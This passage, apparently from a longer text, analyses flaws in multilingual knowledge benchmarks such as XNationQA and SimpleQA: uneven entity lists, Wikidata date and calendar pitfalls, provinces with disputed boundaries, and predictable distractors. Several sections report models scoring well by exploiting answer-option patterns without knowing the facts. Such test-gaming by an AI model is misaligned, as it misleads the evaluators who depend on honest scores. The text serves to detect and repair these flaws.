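In the United States and Mexico, the president is both head of state and head of government, so the definition causes no trouble. The 45 American leaders match the 45 people who have served as president. In the other seven countries, different people hold the two positions. Japan has had five emperors since 1868 and more than sixty prime ministers since the office began in 1885, so the 61 Japanese leaders are almost certainly prime ministers. If XNationQA applied its definition strictly, its questions would cover British monarchs and not Winston Churchill.

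Choosing heads of government was probably sensible, since they are usually the leaders who govern and appear in newspapers. But the published definition doesn't match that choice, so someone adding France, which has a powerful president as well as a prime minister, couldn't tell from the paper whom to include. Wikidata records the two offices separately, so a program can follow either rule if the designer states it.

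No rule that selects leaders by office works for every country. Deng Xiaoping led China for more than a decade without being president or premier, so a list of either office would leave him out. The designer can accept such omissions to keep the rule mechanical, or add these people by hand and publish the additions. A rule also needs a starting date. Mexico has 64 leaders and India 14, largely because Mexico became independent in 1821 and India in 1947.

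### The Colombian towns in SimpleQA

Benchmarks other than XNationQA also have uneven lists. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should be beyond dispute. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) went through all of them in *Whose Facts Count?* and found 128 about Colombia. Of these, 117 ask when a Colombian municipality, such as Sonsón in the department of Antioquia, was founded. These 117 make up one in every 37 SimpleQA questions, and the researchers traced them to a single contributor.

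The cluster of 117 Colombian questions makes SimpleQA look broader than it is. Zahra and colleagues counted 362 questions (8.4%) that refer to the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. More than a third of these refer to Colombia, and without them 234 remain (5.4% of the set). Much of what looks like decent coverage of Latin America is one kind of date that interested one person, which a count by country or region would not show. A model could answer all 117 questions correctly without knowing anything about Colombian music, politics or food.

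A town's official founding date usually comes from the Spanish colonial administration, so a question that asks for it leaves out anyone who lived there earlier. Zahra and colleagues argue that requiring one indisputable answer steers a test towards this sort of fact. XNationQA also favours years and administrative areas.

Spanish wars make up 14% of XNationQA's entities and Indian parks 12%, while Colombian towns make up only 2.7% of SimpleQA. XNationQA was always meant to cover wars and parks, whereas nobody at OpenAI set out to test Colombian local history. The effect is still similar for someone reading the total score.

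Zahra and colleagues also grade every question for cultural bias, but this part of the audit is much weaker. Their rubric scores six dimensions from 0 to 2, such as whether a question assumes a Western frame of reference or rules out oral knowledge, so a question can have a deficit of up to 12. The average deficit was 1.78. Automatic rules produced these scores, and two people independently checked a sample of 52 questions. Zahra and colleagues call this a 10% subsample, but 52 out of 4,326 is 1.2%.

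The two checkers agreed well on whether a question demands a single truth (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On two of the six dimensions, individualist framing and the absence of the Global South, they disagreed more than chance would predict (−0.24 and −0.40). These values were calculated after the two had discussed the disputed items. Every question received the same score on another dimension, reliance on English-language archives, so that dimension can't separate one question from another. The uniform score is also hard to reconcile with the Colombian questions, since 72 of SimpleQA's source links lead to Spanish Wikipedia pages about the towns in those questions.

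The researchers compared SimpleQA with 50 questions they wrote from oral traditions, community knowledge and non-Western science. Their own questions had an average deficit of 0.64. The rubric can therefore distinguish such questions from SimpleQA's, but a good result was likely because the same team wrote both the rubric and the questions.

None of this affects the count of Colombian towns, which needs no rubric. SimpleQA Verified, a corrected 2025 version of the set, had already noted the same concentration. A designer can easily check for it by tabulating questions by country, topic and type of fact, then by contributor or source list, and looking for any cell that holds far more than its share.

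### Other ways to collect entities

DLAMA, a 2023 method by Keleg and Magdy, takes facts from Wikidata about Western countries and about Arab, Asian and South American ones. It keeps only entities that have a name in every test language. This takes little work and avoids machine translation, because volunteers have already written the names.

However, places with names in several languages are usually the ones that foreigners write about. A filter that requires a name in every test language keeps the Taj Mahal but drops the Mahatma Gandhi Marine National Park. It therefore removes much of what is known mainly inside a country, and each added language can remove more. The remaining questions test what the world knows about India more than what Indians share. XNationQA keeps the marine park by translating its name with software, which risks producing a wrong or unfamiliar name.

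Stepanyan and colleagues built SCALE, a larger collection, from three sources. It lists named items, such as the kimono for Japan or the flatbread lavash for Armenia, which other researchers can turn into questions. It covers 29 countries, including five in Africa and four in South America, in 20 languages.

They started with Wikidata, for the same reasons of scale and cost as Tanwar and colleagues, then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to fill the gaps. For each pair of country and subject, such as German clothing or Mexican festivals, they gave the model the Wikidata list and asked for 30 items that were not on it. They repeated this ten times, each time excluding everything the model had already named, which gave up to 300 new items per pair.

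Because models invent things, the researchers ranked the new items by how popular they were in web searches and sent the least popular 30% to three people from the country concerned. The researchers kept an item if at least one person confirmed it. This rule preserves regional customs that most of the country has never heard of, but it also lets errors through. If each checker has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a false item, and the three judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

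The researchers acknowledge that they included the other 70% of the items without checking them. They assumed that popular items are less likely to be invented. That is reasonable for made-up names, but a model can also assign a real, famous thing to the wrong country, and a search ranking would not reveal that mistake.

Using a model to choose the items has another drawback. The model can only list items it has already learned about, so it and others with similar training data should score higher on the resulting questions. SimpleQA had the reverse problem, since OpenAI chose questions partly because its own models got them wrong. In both cases, the benchmark's contents depend on the models available at the time as well as on the countries.

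For the third source, Stepanyan and colleagues asked community members in nine countries, including Ghana, Indonesia and Brazil, to name foods, clothing and festivals, the subjects that Wikidata covered worst. This produced about 200 items per subject that neither the database nor the model had supplied. It was the most expensive step, so it covered nine countries rather than 29. Even in those countries, the project assigned each one a single main language, such as Hindi for India, so it could easily have missed items that Tamil or Bengali speakers would have named.

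For a test like XNationQA, Wikidata can supply most of the parks and leaders, for which official records exist. A model can suggest wars and monuments missing from the lists, provided that a person checks every suggestion. Checking a few hundred additions takes little work for a benchmark of 1,760 entities. Local people are most useful for deciding which of the 255 Spanish wars a Spaniard would be expected to know, since neither Wikipedia nor Wikidata records this.

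## Setting the correct dates and places

Each entity needs one correct answer, which XNationQA usually takes from Wikidata. This works well for undisputed facts like Olaf Scholz's birth year. But some wars have several accepted starting dates, and some parks lie in two provinces, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark some well-informed answers as wrong.

### When a war began

The usual date for the start of the Second World War is September 1939, when Germany invaded Poland and Britain declared war. China had been fighting Japan's full-scale invasion since July 1937, and since 2017 its school textbooks have dated the war against Japan from 1931, when Japan seized Manchuria. The Soviet Union entered in 1941 after Germany attacked it, and the United States entered later that year after Japan attacked it. Russians commemorate the Great Patriotic War of 1941 to 1945, which leaves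 out the first two years of the wider war.

All four of XNationQA's published war questions ask for the date according to American history or in American historical accounts, which suggests that the answer may depend on the country. But Wikidata has one general entry for the whole of World War II, so a program that reads the start year from it will get the same year for every country. If the key is 1939, a Russian who follows the instruction and answers 1941 will be marked wrong.

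Only one of the four wordings asks when the war started. The others ask when it happened, occurred or took place, but the answer key always gives the start year. The American Revolutionary War lasted from 1775 to 1783, so 1781, the year of the decisive siege at Yorktown, is a true answer to the other three questions. Tanwar and colleagues gave GPT-4 only one wording per entity in each language, so if they chose it at random, about three-quarters of its war questions did not ask when the war started.

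Even a question that asks only when a war started can have more than one reasonable answer. Many reference works date the Vietnam War from 1955, when the United States set up a military advisory group for South Vietnam. An American could also reasonably answer 1964, when Congress authorised the use of force, or 1965, when American combat troops landed.

### Birth years that depend on the calendar

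George Washington was born on 11 February 1731 by the calendar then in use, and on 22 February 1732 by the modern one. Britain and its colonies still used the Julian calendar, which was eleven days behind the Gregorian calendar that most of the world uses now. They also began the legal year on 25 March, so his February birthday still fell in 1731. Britain changed both rules in 1752.

Sometimes records conflict. The church register in Stalin's home town gives his birth date as December 1878, but the Soviet Union counted his birthdays from December 1879. Early rulers may have no birth record, and historians have proposed 742, 747 and 748 as Charlemagne's birth year. XNationQA largely avoids this problem because its leaders held modern offices, but a designer who added medieval monarchs would often face it.

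### What Wikidata stores with a date

Wikidata can store much of this uncertainty because each date has a timestamp, a code for its precision and a label for its calendar. The precision code is 11 for an exact day, 10 for a month, 9 for a year, 8 for a decade and 7 for a century. According to Wikidata's *Help:Dates*, an editor whose source gives only "1620s" should enter a year such as 1625 and set the precision to a decade. A program that reads only the year will put 1625 in the answer key as if it were exact.

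Editors record other doubts in qualifiers, which are notes attached to a value. One marks a date as "circa", and others give the earliest and latest possible dates. A Wikidata entry can also hold several birth dates, each ranked as preferred, normal or deprecated. A program that takes the first value it finds may pick one that editors have already rejected.

Wikidata labels each date as Julian or Gregorian. When an editor types a date by hand, it assumes Gregorian from 1583 onwards and Julian before that, although Britain kept the Julian calendar until 1752 and Russia until 1918. Editors can change the label, but no field records which day the source counted as the start of the year. If someone copied "11 February 1731" from a colonial document and correctly marked it as Julian, a program would convert it to 22 February 1731, a year too early.

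Software can also introduce errors. Wikimedia's specification writes a year without a month or day in the form 1952-00-00, and notes that some programs may read this as 31 December 1951. The query service, which researchers use to extract many facts at once, has a different problem. According to a user's bug report on Wikimedia's tracker, it converts Julian dates to Gregorian ones but still labels them Julian. For example, it returns 22 June 1498 as 1 July 1498.

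Converting a date from the Julian to the Gregorian calendar changes the answer to a birth-year question only when the date moves from December into January. Isaac Newton was born on Christmas Day 1642 in the Julian calendar then used in England, which is 4 January 1643 in the Gregorian calendar. The calendars have differed by 10 to 13 days since 1582, so the year changes for about 3% of Julian dates.

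The many false birthdays on 1 January matter even less, because the year is usually right. In February 2022, Wikidata had 23,879 birth dates on 1 January and 10,999 on 2 January, partly because other databases use 1 January when they have only the year.

Dates are harder to set for countries that use neither the Julian nor the Gregorian calendar. Wikidata supports only those two, and Wikimedia lists open requests for others, including the Hebrew calendar and the Solar Hijri calendar used in Iran. Iran's year begins in March, so a birth year recorded only as 1320 can't be converted to a single Gregorian year. The person could have been born in 1941 or 1942.

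### Parks and monuments in more than one place

The Wuyi Mountains example has two correct answers. XNationQA's answer key lists Fujian, but the park extends into Jiangxi. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's page *Wuyishan National Park (Jiangxi Area)* gives the park's area as 1,280 square kilometres, of which 279 (21.8%) are in Jiangxi. China Daily's *China to establish national park for Wuyi Mountain in Fujian, Jiangxi* (2021) reported that the Chinese government's approval of the park in October 2021 also named both provinces.

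Checking the key against one official source could have made the mistake look correct. That same month, a Fujian government (2021) web page placed the park "in Fujian province". By 2023, another Fujian government (2023) page described it as straddling both provinces. Fujian is still the better answer if the question asks where most of the park lies, but none of XNationQA's four wordings asks that.

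Mount Wuyi is also a World Heritage Site, with different borders. It was entirely in Fujian when UNESCO listed it in 1999. The *Mount Wuyi* page on World Heritage Site, an enthusiasts' website, records that an extension in 2017 added 7,069 hectares in Jiangxi. That is about 7% of the site's 107,044 hectares, the total given in the Wildlife Institute of India's *Mount Wuyi (911)*. The institute's description still places the site in Fujian. Yicai Global's *UNESCO Inscribes China's Wuyishan on Both World Cultural Heritage and World Natural* reported that the extension gave Jiangxi its first place listed for both culture and nature. A reader from Jiangxi would have good reason to name their own province as its location.

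The Shennongjia site in Hubei changed in the same way in 2021, when UNESCO added a nature reserve in neighbouring Chongqing, according to CGTN's *Chongqing nature reserve added to Shennongjia world heritage site* (2021). CGTN calls the enlarged site "Hubei Shennongjia". A question that used this name would give away Hubei as an answer but omit Chongqing, the newer one.

The correct location of a park can change when administrative boundaries are redrawn. India's Valley of Flowers National Park was in Uttar Pradesh until 2000, when the government split off part of the state as Uttaranchal, renamed Uttarakhand in 2007. Hemis National Park was in Jammu and Kashmir until 2019 and is now in Ladakh. A model's training data includes texts from all these periods, so an outdated answer may reflect a gap in its information about boundary changes, not about the park.

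Disputed territory raises a harder problem, because the wording of a question can imply that one side's claim is correct. UNESCO listed the ancient city of Chersonese in Crimea as a Ukrainian site in 2013, and Russia annexed Crimea the following year. The answer to both "Where in Ukraine is Chersonese?" and "Where in Russia is Chersonese?" is Sevastopol, but the first question assumes the city is Ukrainian territory and the second assumes it is Russian. UNESCO avoids the issue for the Old City of Jerusalem by listing it under no country. A benchmark organised by country can't do that, so the designer has to adopt a published rule, such as following UNESCO's list, or leave such sites out.

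### How much multiple choice absorbs

A defender of XNationQA can reply that small disputes over dates rarely affect the score, because the wrong options are five to ten years away from the year marked correct. Someone who thinks Washington was born in 1731 will still choose 1732, and someone who thinks of 1776 will choose 1775.

Suppose that a well-informed person believes in a year that is *d* years from the key, and picks the closest option available. The key is *d* years away from that belief. The nearest possible wrong option is 5 − *d* years away, so the key is certain to be closer only if

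*d* < 5 − *d*

For whole years, this means a dispute of one or two years is harmless. If the dispute is three or four years, the result depends on which wrong options the program drew. If it is five to ten years, the rival date can appear as a wrong option.

Stalin's two birth years therefore cause no problem. Neither do 1937 and 1941 as start dates for the Second World War if the key is 1939, since both are two years away. The Chinese date of 1931 is eight years away, so someone who learned it at school could find it among the wrong options. The same could happen with Charlemagne, whose possible birth years are up to six years apart. For the Vietnam War, if the key is 1955, both 1964 and 1965 are in the range from which the program draws wrong options. The program needs three of the twelve years in that range. If it picks them at random without repeats, at least one of the two will appear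 45% of the time.

Long wars cause trouble even when nobody disputes the dates. For the American Revolutionary War, the possible wrong years are 1765 to 1770 and 1780 to 1785. Four of them, 1780 to 1783, fall inside the war. On the same assumption about the draw, the chance that at least one appears is

1 − (8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10) ≈ 75%

For a war that lasted ten years or more, the chance rises to 91%, so most questions asking when such a war "took place" offer at least two true answers.

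Models don't necessarily get 75% of such questions wrong, because people commonly date an event by its start and a model may do the same. Tanwar and colleagues report scores averaged over the four wordings, which hides the effect of the ambiguity, but anyone with the individual answers could measure it. If models do worse on the three vaguer wordings for wars of five years or more, but not for shorter ones, the ambiguity is lowering their scores. Replacing "happened" and "took place" with "began" and "broke out" would remove the problem with almost no effort.

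Places have no such margin, because the program can keep a true location out of the wrong options only if the answer key lists it. If the key lists only Fujian for the Wuyi Mountains, Jiangxi will be among the three wrong options about one time in ten. Tanwar and colleagues attached the options to the entity before translating them, so one bad draw would affect all 28 versions of the question. The Great Wall runs through 15 of China's provinces and regions, so a key that lists only one would produce at least one other correct option more than 80% of the time.

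Written answers also remove the protection that multiple-choice options give when a date has more than one legitimate answer. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), a comparison of five history benchmarks, reports that scores fall sharply when tests move from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, and treats this as a sign that models recognise answers better than they reason about them. But a model that writes "1941" for the Second World War also loses a point it would probably have won by choosing among four options, unless the answer key accepts legitimate alternatives.

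### HiST-LLM: making the doubt part of the answer

A benchmark can handle uncertainty by asking about it, as *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* does. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues presented this test in 2024 and built it from the Seshat Global History Databank, which historians and archaeologists have been compiling since 2011. The test uses data on about 600 past societies, mostly between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE, including whether each had features such as writing or professional soldiers. Every record has a date range, a scholarly reference and a short explanation of why the feature was recorded as it was.

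A question asks whether a feature was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent in a given society during a given period. "Present" and "absent" mean there is direct evidence. The two inferred answers mean direct evidence is missing or limited, but indirect evidence suggests the answer. For example, surviving inscriptions would make writing "present", while signs of a complex tax system with no surviving texts might make it "inferred present". The correct answer therefore depends on both what historians believe and how strong their evidence is.

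Research assistants entered the data under the supervision of established scholars. Outside experts had reviewed 14,000 of the 36,000 records, and the researchers expect review to change fewer than 5% of the rest. At 5%, about 1,100 answers in the key would be wrong, too few to explain the models' low scores.

Hauser and colleagues tested seven models in August 2024. Because 47% of the correct answers are "present", they used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four possible answers. A model that always answers "present" gets 25%. The scores ranged from 33.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 46.0% for GPT-4-Turbo.

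The Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists plain accuracy on all 36,577 questions for seven models, and it ranges from 38.9% to 53.2%. Two of the models did worse than always answering "present", which would score about 47%.

The models may have struggled partly because they had to separate recorded facts from inferred ones, a distinction that depends in part on the databank's own conventions. To check this, the researchers also scored the models on "present" and "absent" alone. They scored between 57.6% and 63.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Because the two tests have different chance levels, the researchers rescaled both so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%. On this scale, GPT-4-Turbo scored 28% with four answers and 20% with two, and GPT-4o scored 26% on both. The other five models did better with two answers, but only by 2 to 6 points. The best score with two answers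 was only 26%, so the models' main weakness was not knowing whether the feature existed.

The models did better on earlier periods. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3% on societies from 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on those after 1500 CE. This is probably because early societies are simpler to describe, with many features plainly absent. Scores varied less by region, though most models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

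These scores are more than two years old. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested newer models on a benchmark based on the Chinese imperial examinations. The models were competitive with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on reasoning tasks, but on questions that required precise facts they were still far behind historians who could consult reference works.

HiST-LLM's design could work for XNationQA with little change. The answer key for a leader's birth could give a year and a status, such as recorded, approximate or disputed, and a separate question could ask for the status. This would suit Charlemagne better than a year alone. It would add little for modern presidents, nearly all of whom have a recorded birth date.

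### XLQA: different answers for different places

Another approach is to let the answer depend on who is asking. *XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to translate 3,000 English questions from existing sets into seven other languages, then to search the web for an answer suited to each language's region. When the question is how long the Twin Towers took to build, the English answer refers to the World Trade Center in New York and the Korean answer to the LG Twin Towers in Seoul.

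When answers differed between languages, three speakers of each language checked whether the answer was correct and whether the question was locale-sensitive, meaning that the right answer depends on the region. Roh and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of the three agreed on both points. They classified 2,356 of the 3,000 questions as locale-sensitive. They report this as 73.9%, but 2,356 out of 3,000 is 78.5%.

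Either figure is probably too high. The examples of locale-sensitive questions include who won *America's Got Talent* in 2015 and who coaches the Toronto Raptors. Neither answer depends on where the question is asked, though the Raptors' coach changes over time. At least some of the conflicting answers must therefore come from outdated pages or search errors, not from cultural differences.

The models scored much lower on the conflicting questions. Gemma 3, an open Google model, matched the answer key exactly on 42.7% of questions without a conflict and 20.1% of those with one, averaged over the eight languages. Its score also fell in English, from 59.1% to 37.7%, though the original answers were in English. The conflicting questions must therefore be harder, so missing local knowledge can't explain the whole drop. GPT-4.1 scored 88% overall, but it had also generated the answers, so its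 score mostly measures consistency with its own output.

Roh and colleagues also tested an instruction that emphasised the locale. With it, the average score of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, rose from 23.5 to 33.0 on a measure of word overlap with the answer key, and its score in Japanese rose from 19.0 to 44.0. Models evidently have some local answers that they don't give unprompted, as in the Japanese pumpkin example.

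XNationQA mainly tests whether a model gives the same fact in every language, and answer keys that vary by language would interfere with this. If the key dated the start of the Second World War to 1937 in Chinese and 1939 in English, different answers would no longer show inconsistency. Language also does not reliably identify a country, since a question in Spanish may come from Mexico or Spain. It is simpler to name the country in the question. For example, "In which year did the United States enter the Second World War?" has the answer 1941 in all seven languages.

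### Accepting a range, or dropping the question

A test with written answers can accept a range of dates. For Charlemagne's birth year, the designer could count any year from 742 to 748 as correct. The range should come from what historians have proposed, since a fixed allowance of, say, five years for every entity would also accept wrong answers about Scholz. Multiple-choice questions can offer periods, such as "the 740s", provided that none of the wrong options contains a serious rival date.

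The easiest solution is to drop disputed questions, as XLQA does when its checkers can't agree. But disputes are more common for early periods and border regions, so dropping disputed questions leaves a test that overrepresents modern and less contested history. Designers who drop questions should publish how many they dropped for each country and topic.

None of these methods is appropriate when one side's account is false. Some governments deny massacres that historians have documented, and a benchmark should not accept the denial as a regional variant. *Preserving Historical Truth* describes a set of 500 contested events from 45 countries, each with a factual account and a revisionist one, and uses it to measure how often models repeat the revisionist version. Calling an account revisionist is a judgement, so readers must be able to check the evidence for it as easily as the evidence for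 a date.

### Checking one date and one place

A person can check a single entity in a few minutes. For a date, such as the start of the American Revolutionary War:

1. Read the full Wikidata statement, including its precision, calendar, rank, qualifiers and reference. Reject any value with a precision coarser than a year.
2. Compare it with a standard history from the country concerned and one from elsewhere. Both should give 1775, when fighting broke out at Lexington and Concord.
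3. Write down the end date and any rival start dates.
4. Make every wording ask when the war began.
5. Remove any wrong option that is a rival date or, for wordings that don't ask for the start, falls between 1775 and 1783.

For a place, such as the Wuyi Mountains:

1. Find the current boundary in a document from the body that manages or designated the whole site, not one from a single province.
2. List every province it touches, with the share of the area in each if available. Here that is Fujian with 78% and Jiangxi with 22%.
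3. Check whether the boundary, the province's name or the territory's status has changed, and record the date of the source.
4. Either accept both provinces or ask which one contains most of the park. If the question still asks only where the park is, keep Jiangxi out of the wrong options.

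## Writing the questions and the wrong options

Once each entity has a checked answer, the designer writes a question and chooses three wrong options. Tanwar and colleagues wrote the questions by hand and used a program with two simple rules to choose the wrong options. Anyone who knows the rule for dates can find nearly every right year without reading the question.

### Naming the country

Every published template names a country, as in "In which part of China is ___ situated?" or "What is the birthyear of the German leader ___?" The English is sometimes faulty. One war template reads "Historical accounts from American indicate ___ occur in?", and software then translated it into six languages.

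Naming the country makes a question unambiguous. "When did the Civil War begin?" has the answer 1861 in the United States, 1936 in Spain and 1642 in England. But it also means the model doesn't have to infer the country, as it does in ordinary conversation. When asked in Japanese, GPT-4o said pumpkins were orange, but it said they were green once the question mentioned Japan.

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much worse models do when they have to infer the country from the language of the question. They gave seven models questions with two options, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". One version was in the local language and mentioned no country. The other was in English and began with a sentence like "I live in Russia". Models usually did at least 10 points better on the second version. The gap was 35 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 22 for the larger Gemma 2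 27B, and 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali.

These gaps combine the effects of context and language, because the version that named the country was also in English, the models' strongest language. Adding a single local word, such as a dish or a currency, to the version without a country greatly narrowed the gap, so most of it came from the missing context rather than weak Russian or Bengali.

Naming the country made the models' short stories more alike and more stereotyped. This doesn't matter for questions about a birth year, which has one right answer, but it could affect questions about food or festivals.

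A test of knowledge should name the country. To also test whether models use that knowledge, a designer can add a small set of questions that replace the country's name with a hint, such as a price in pesos, and report the difference between the two scores.

### Finding the year without the question

For a year, XNationQA's program makes each wrong option by adding or subtracting a number between 5 and 10. Suppose the options are 1768, 1775, 1781 and 1784. The right year must be 5 to 10 years from each of the others, and only one option is:

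| Option | Years from the other three | All between 5 and 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 1768 | 7, 13, 16 | No |
| 1775 | 7, 6, 9 | Yes |
| 1781 | 13, 6, 3 | No |
| 1784 | 16, 9, 3 | No |

Elimination finds the answer more than 99% of the time. Two wrong years on the same side of the right one are at most 5 years apart, and two on opposite sides are at least 10 years apart. A wrong year can therefore pass the test only when its distances from the other wrong years are exactly 5 or 10. The program picks three wrong years from 12 possible ones, which gives 220 sets, and only two of these sets include a wrong year that passes.

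A cruder trick works without knowing the rule. If each wrong year is equally likely to fall before or after the right one, the chance that exactly one of the three falls before it is

3 × (1/2)³ = 37.5%

Suppose a question offers four years, and each of the three wrong years is independently as likely to fall before the right year as after it. Exactly one wrong year falls before the right year in 37.5% of questions, and exactly two do in another 37.5%. The right year is then one of the two middle years in 75% of questions, and a model that always picks the second-earliest year scores 37.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

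These figures assume that the program followed the published rule, drew each sign independently and made all four options different. If it drew three different years at once from the twelve, the 75% would become 82% and the 37.5% would become 41%. If it allowed repeats, about 24% of questions would offer the same wrong year twice, which rules that year out.

The weak models didn't exploit the flaw. On leaders, Bloomz averaged 23.9% and Aya 21.6% across the seven languages, which is about chance. The stronger models are harder to judge. Mixtral-8x7B scored 89% on leaders in English but only 33% in Japanese and 28% in Chinese. The arithmetic is the same in every language, so a model using only the years should have scored about the same in all three. Mixtral more likely remembered birth years, though it may also have followed instructions poorly in Japanese and Chinese. Newer models are a greater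 concern because they reason step by step and may have learned the rule from Tanwar and colleagues' paper.

### Place names that contain the answer

For a question about where a place is, the program draws the three wrong options at random from the country's other administrative areas. These options have no pattern like that of the dates, but the question itself can contain the answer. For example, the World Heritage Site "Historic Centre of Oaxaca and Archaeological Site of Monte Albán" is in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. Puebla, Guanajuato, Zacatecas, Querétaro and Campeche also contain World Heritage Sites with the state's name in their titles. Some parks, such as Indiana Dunes and Hawaiʻi Volcanoes, have the same problem. If the benchmark keeps these names, a model can answer by matching words.

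A question that asks which prefecture contains the UNESCO site "Historic Monuments of Ancient Kyoto (Kyoto, Uji and Otsu Cities)" has two correct answers, because Otsu is in the neighbouring prefecture of Shiga. A model that matches the words will pick Kyoto, and the answer key will probably list Kyoto too.

How many points models gain this way depends on which names XNationQA kept and whether the translation software spelled the name and the option alike. This could help explain why monuments were the easiest topic for most models. Even LLaMA-2-7B, which averaged 41% over the whole test, got 82% of the monument questions right in English.

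Random draws also make some wrong options easy to reject. About 20 of the 50 American states have no national park, so none of them can be the answer to a question about a park's location. If the program draws wrong options from all the states, a model that rejects these 20 and guesses among the remaining options will score about 41% without reading the park's name. The model only needs to know which states have parks, which is much less than the question was meant to test.

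### Answering from the options alone

Researchers have long checked for clues in the answer options by hiding the question and showing the model only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four models on three sets of questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by up to 33 points.

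Newer models can also answer many questions correctly from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), GPT-5 did so for 55.7% of a set of school science questions. The researchers also read the reasoning written by three other models. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out absurd options or guessed what the question had been. Their guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when they got the answer right and 9% of the time when they got it wrong. A good score without the question can therefore come from real knowledge as well as from badly written options.

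Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine uses to examine candidates for appeal court judgeships. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options eight times in shuffled order, without the question, and picked the right one 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov then dropped every question that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times. Haiku's score on the remaining 8,128 fell to 20.4%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Filtering the questions with one model did not remove the clues that stronger models could use.

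Most of the other models did no better than their habits of position would predict. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, which looks like a sign of clues in the options, but it chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov calculated what each model would earn from habit alone:

habit score = sum over the four positions of (how often the model picks the position × how often the answer is there)

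For Llama this gives 28.7%, leaving half a point for anything it found in the text. GPT-5.6 kept an excess of 26.5 points.

Ovcharov also checked whether the models had memorised the exam, which had been public since 2024, by hiding one wrong option and asking for its exact wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the option nearly word for word in 8.6% of cases, but when the question was removed, it did no better on those items than on the others. The models seem instead to have recognised the option that sounded like real law. In one question about what children under 14 may do on their own, the right option is "minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can spot the real phrase without seeing the question.

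XNationQA should be less vulnerable to this because an option like "1958" or "Fujian" is neither true nor false on its own. Its clues come mainly from how the program selects the options, so they are easier to remove.

Some evidence also suggests that models don't rely on clues in the answer options when they can see the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to detect that reliance and found none in 12 models. This is reassuring about older models, but a model that doesn't know a leader's birth year may still use clues in the options.

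### Repairing the options

Uneven spacing alone doesn't repair the date rule. If the program added or subtracted anything from 2 to 25 years, elimination would often fail, but the right year would still be one of the middle two in 75% of questions. The program has to choose the right year's position at random as well:

1. Draw three gaps, each from 5 to 10 years.
2. Pick at random whether the right year will be the earliest, second, third or latest option.
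3. Fill in the other years from the gaps.

A question about 1775 gets the options 1760, 1766, 1775 and 1780 when the gaps are 6, 9 and 5 years and the right year is in third place. The program would have been equally likely to produce these four years if any of the others had been correct, so the options contain no information about the answer. Every wrong year is still at least five years from the right one, which protects the score against small disputes over dates.

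In a question about a leader's birth year, the outermost option can be 30 years from the right one, which is sometimes implausible. For example, the options for a head of government born in 1975 might include 2005. The designer can instead use the birth years of others who held the same office. For Olaf Scholz (1958), the wrong options could be the birth years of Gerhard Schröder (1944), Angela Merkel (1954) and Friedrich Merz (1955). This makes the question harder, since Merz was born only three years before Scholz.

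In questions about places, neighbouring provinces make better wrong options than distant ones, provided that the designer has checked that the place does not extend into them. Fujian borders Zhejiang, Guangdong and Jiangxi, but the Wuyi Mountains park extends into Jiangxi, so a question asking for the park's province needs a third wrong option from further away. For American parks, the program that generates the options should draw only from states that have a national park. It should also search each entity's name for the answer in all seven languages, so that the designer can shorten any name that contains it or drop the question.

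Asking a model to write the wrong options is riskier. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU, used this method to lower scores. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 benchmarks and several repaired versions using 19 rules that educators follow when writing exams, such as having only one right answer and making every wrong option plausible. It found that the new MMLU-Pro options did lower scores, but some were implausible and others were correct. Ovcharov also tried rewriting wrong options, and scores fell to 16.8% when models saw the options without the question. A score that far below chance means the options still give away information about the answer, because a model can gain points by avoiding the option it finds most convincing.

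Making all the options the same kind of thing does make it harder for a model to guess the answer from the options alone. One question in the 2025 study of reasoning models asked for an example of an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" without seeing the question, because the other options were a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, which all belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. XNationQA's options already match in this way, since they are always four years or four places.

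A designer should still run an options-only control, which takes little compute. Putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn requires 1,760 × 4 = 7,040 short prompts per language. A model that ignores the content of the options will average exactly 25% over the four positions, even if it prefers certain positions. The 300 questions about leaders are enough to reveal a large flaw, since luck moves a score on that many questions by about 5 points either way. The control should use the strongest available model, because weaker ones may miss clues. A short program that applies the elimination rule is an even stricter check on the dates. Neither control will detect clues in the question itself, such as the name Oaxaca.

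### Short free answers

SimpleQA avoids these problems by offering no options. The model writes a short answer, and another model compares it with the answer key and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report that they read 300 graded answers themselves and disagreed with the grader on two.

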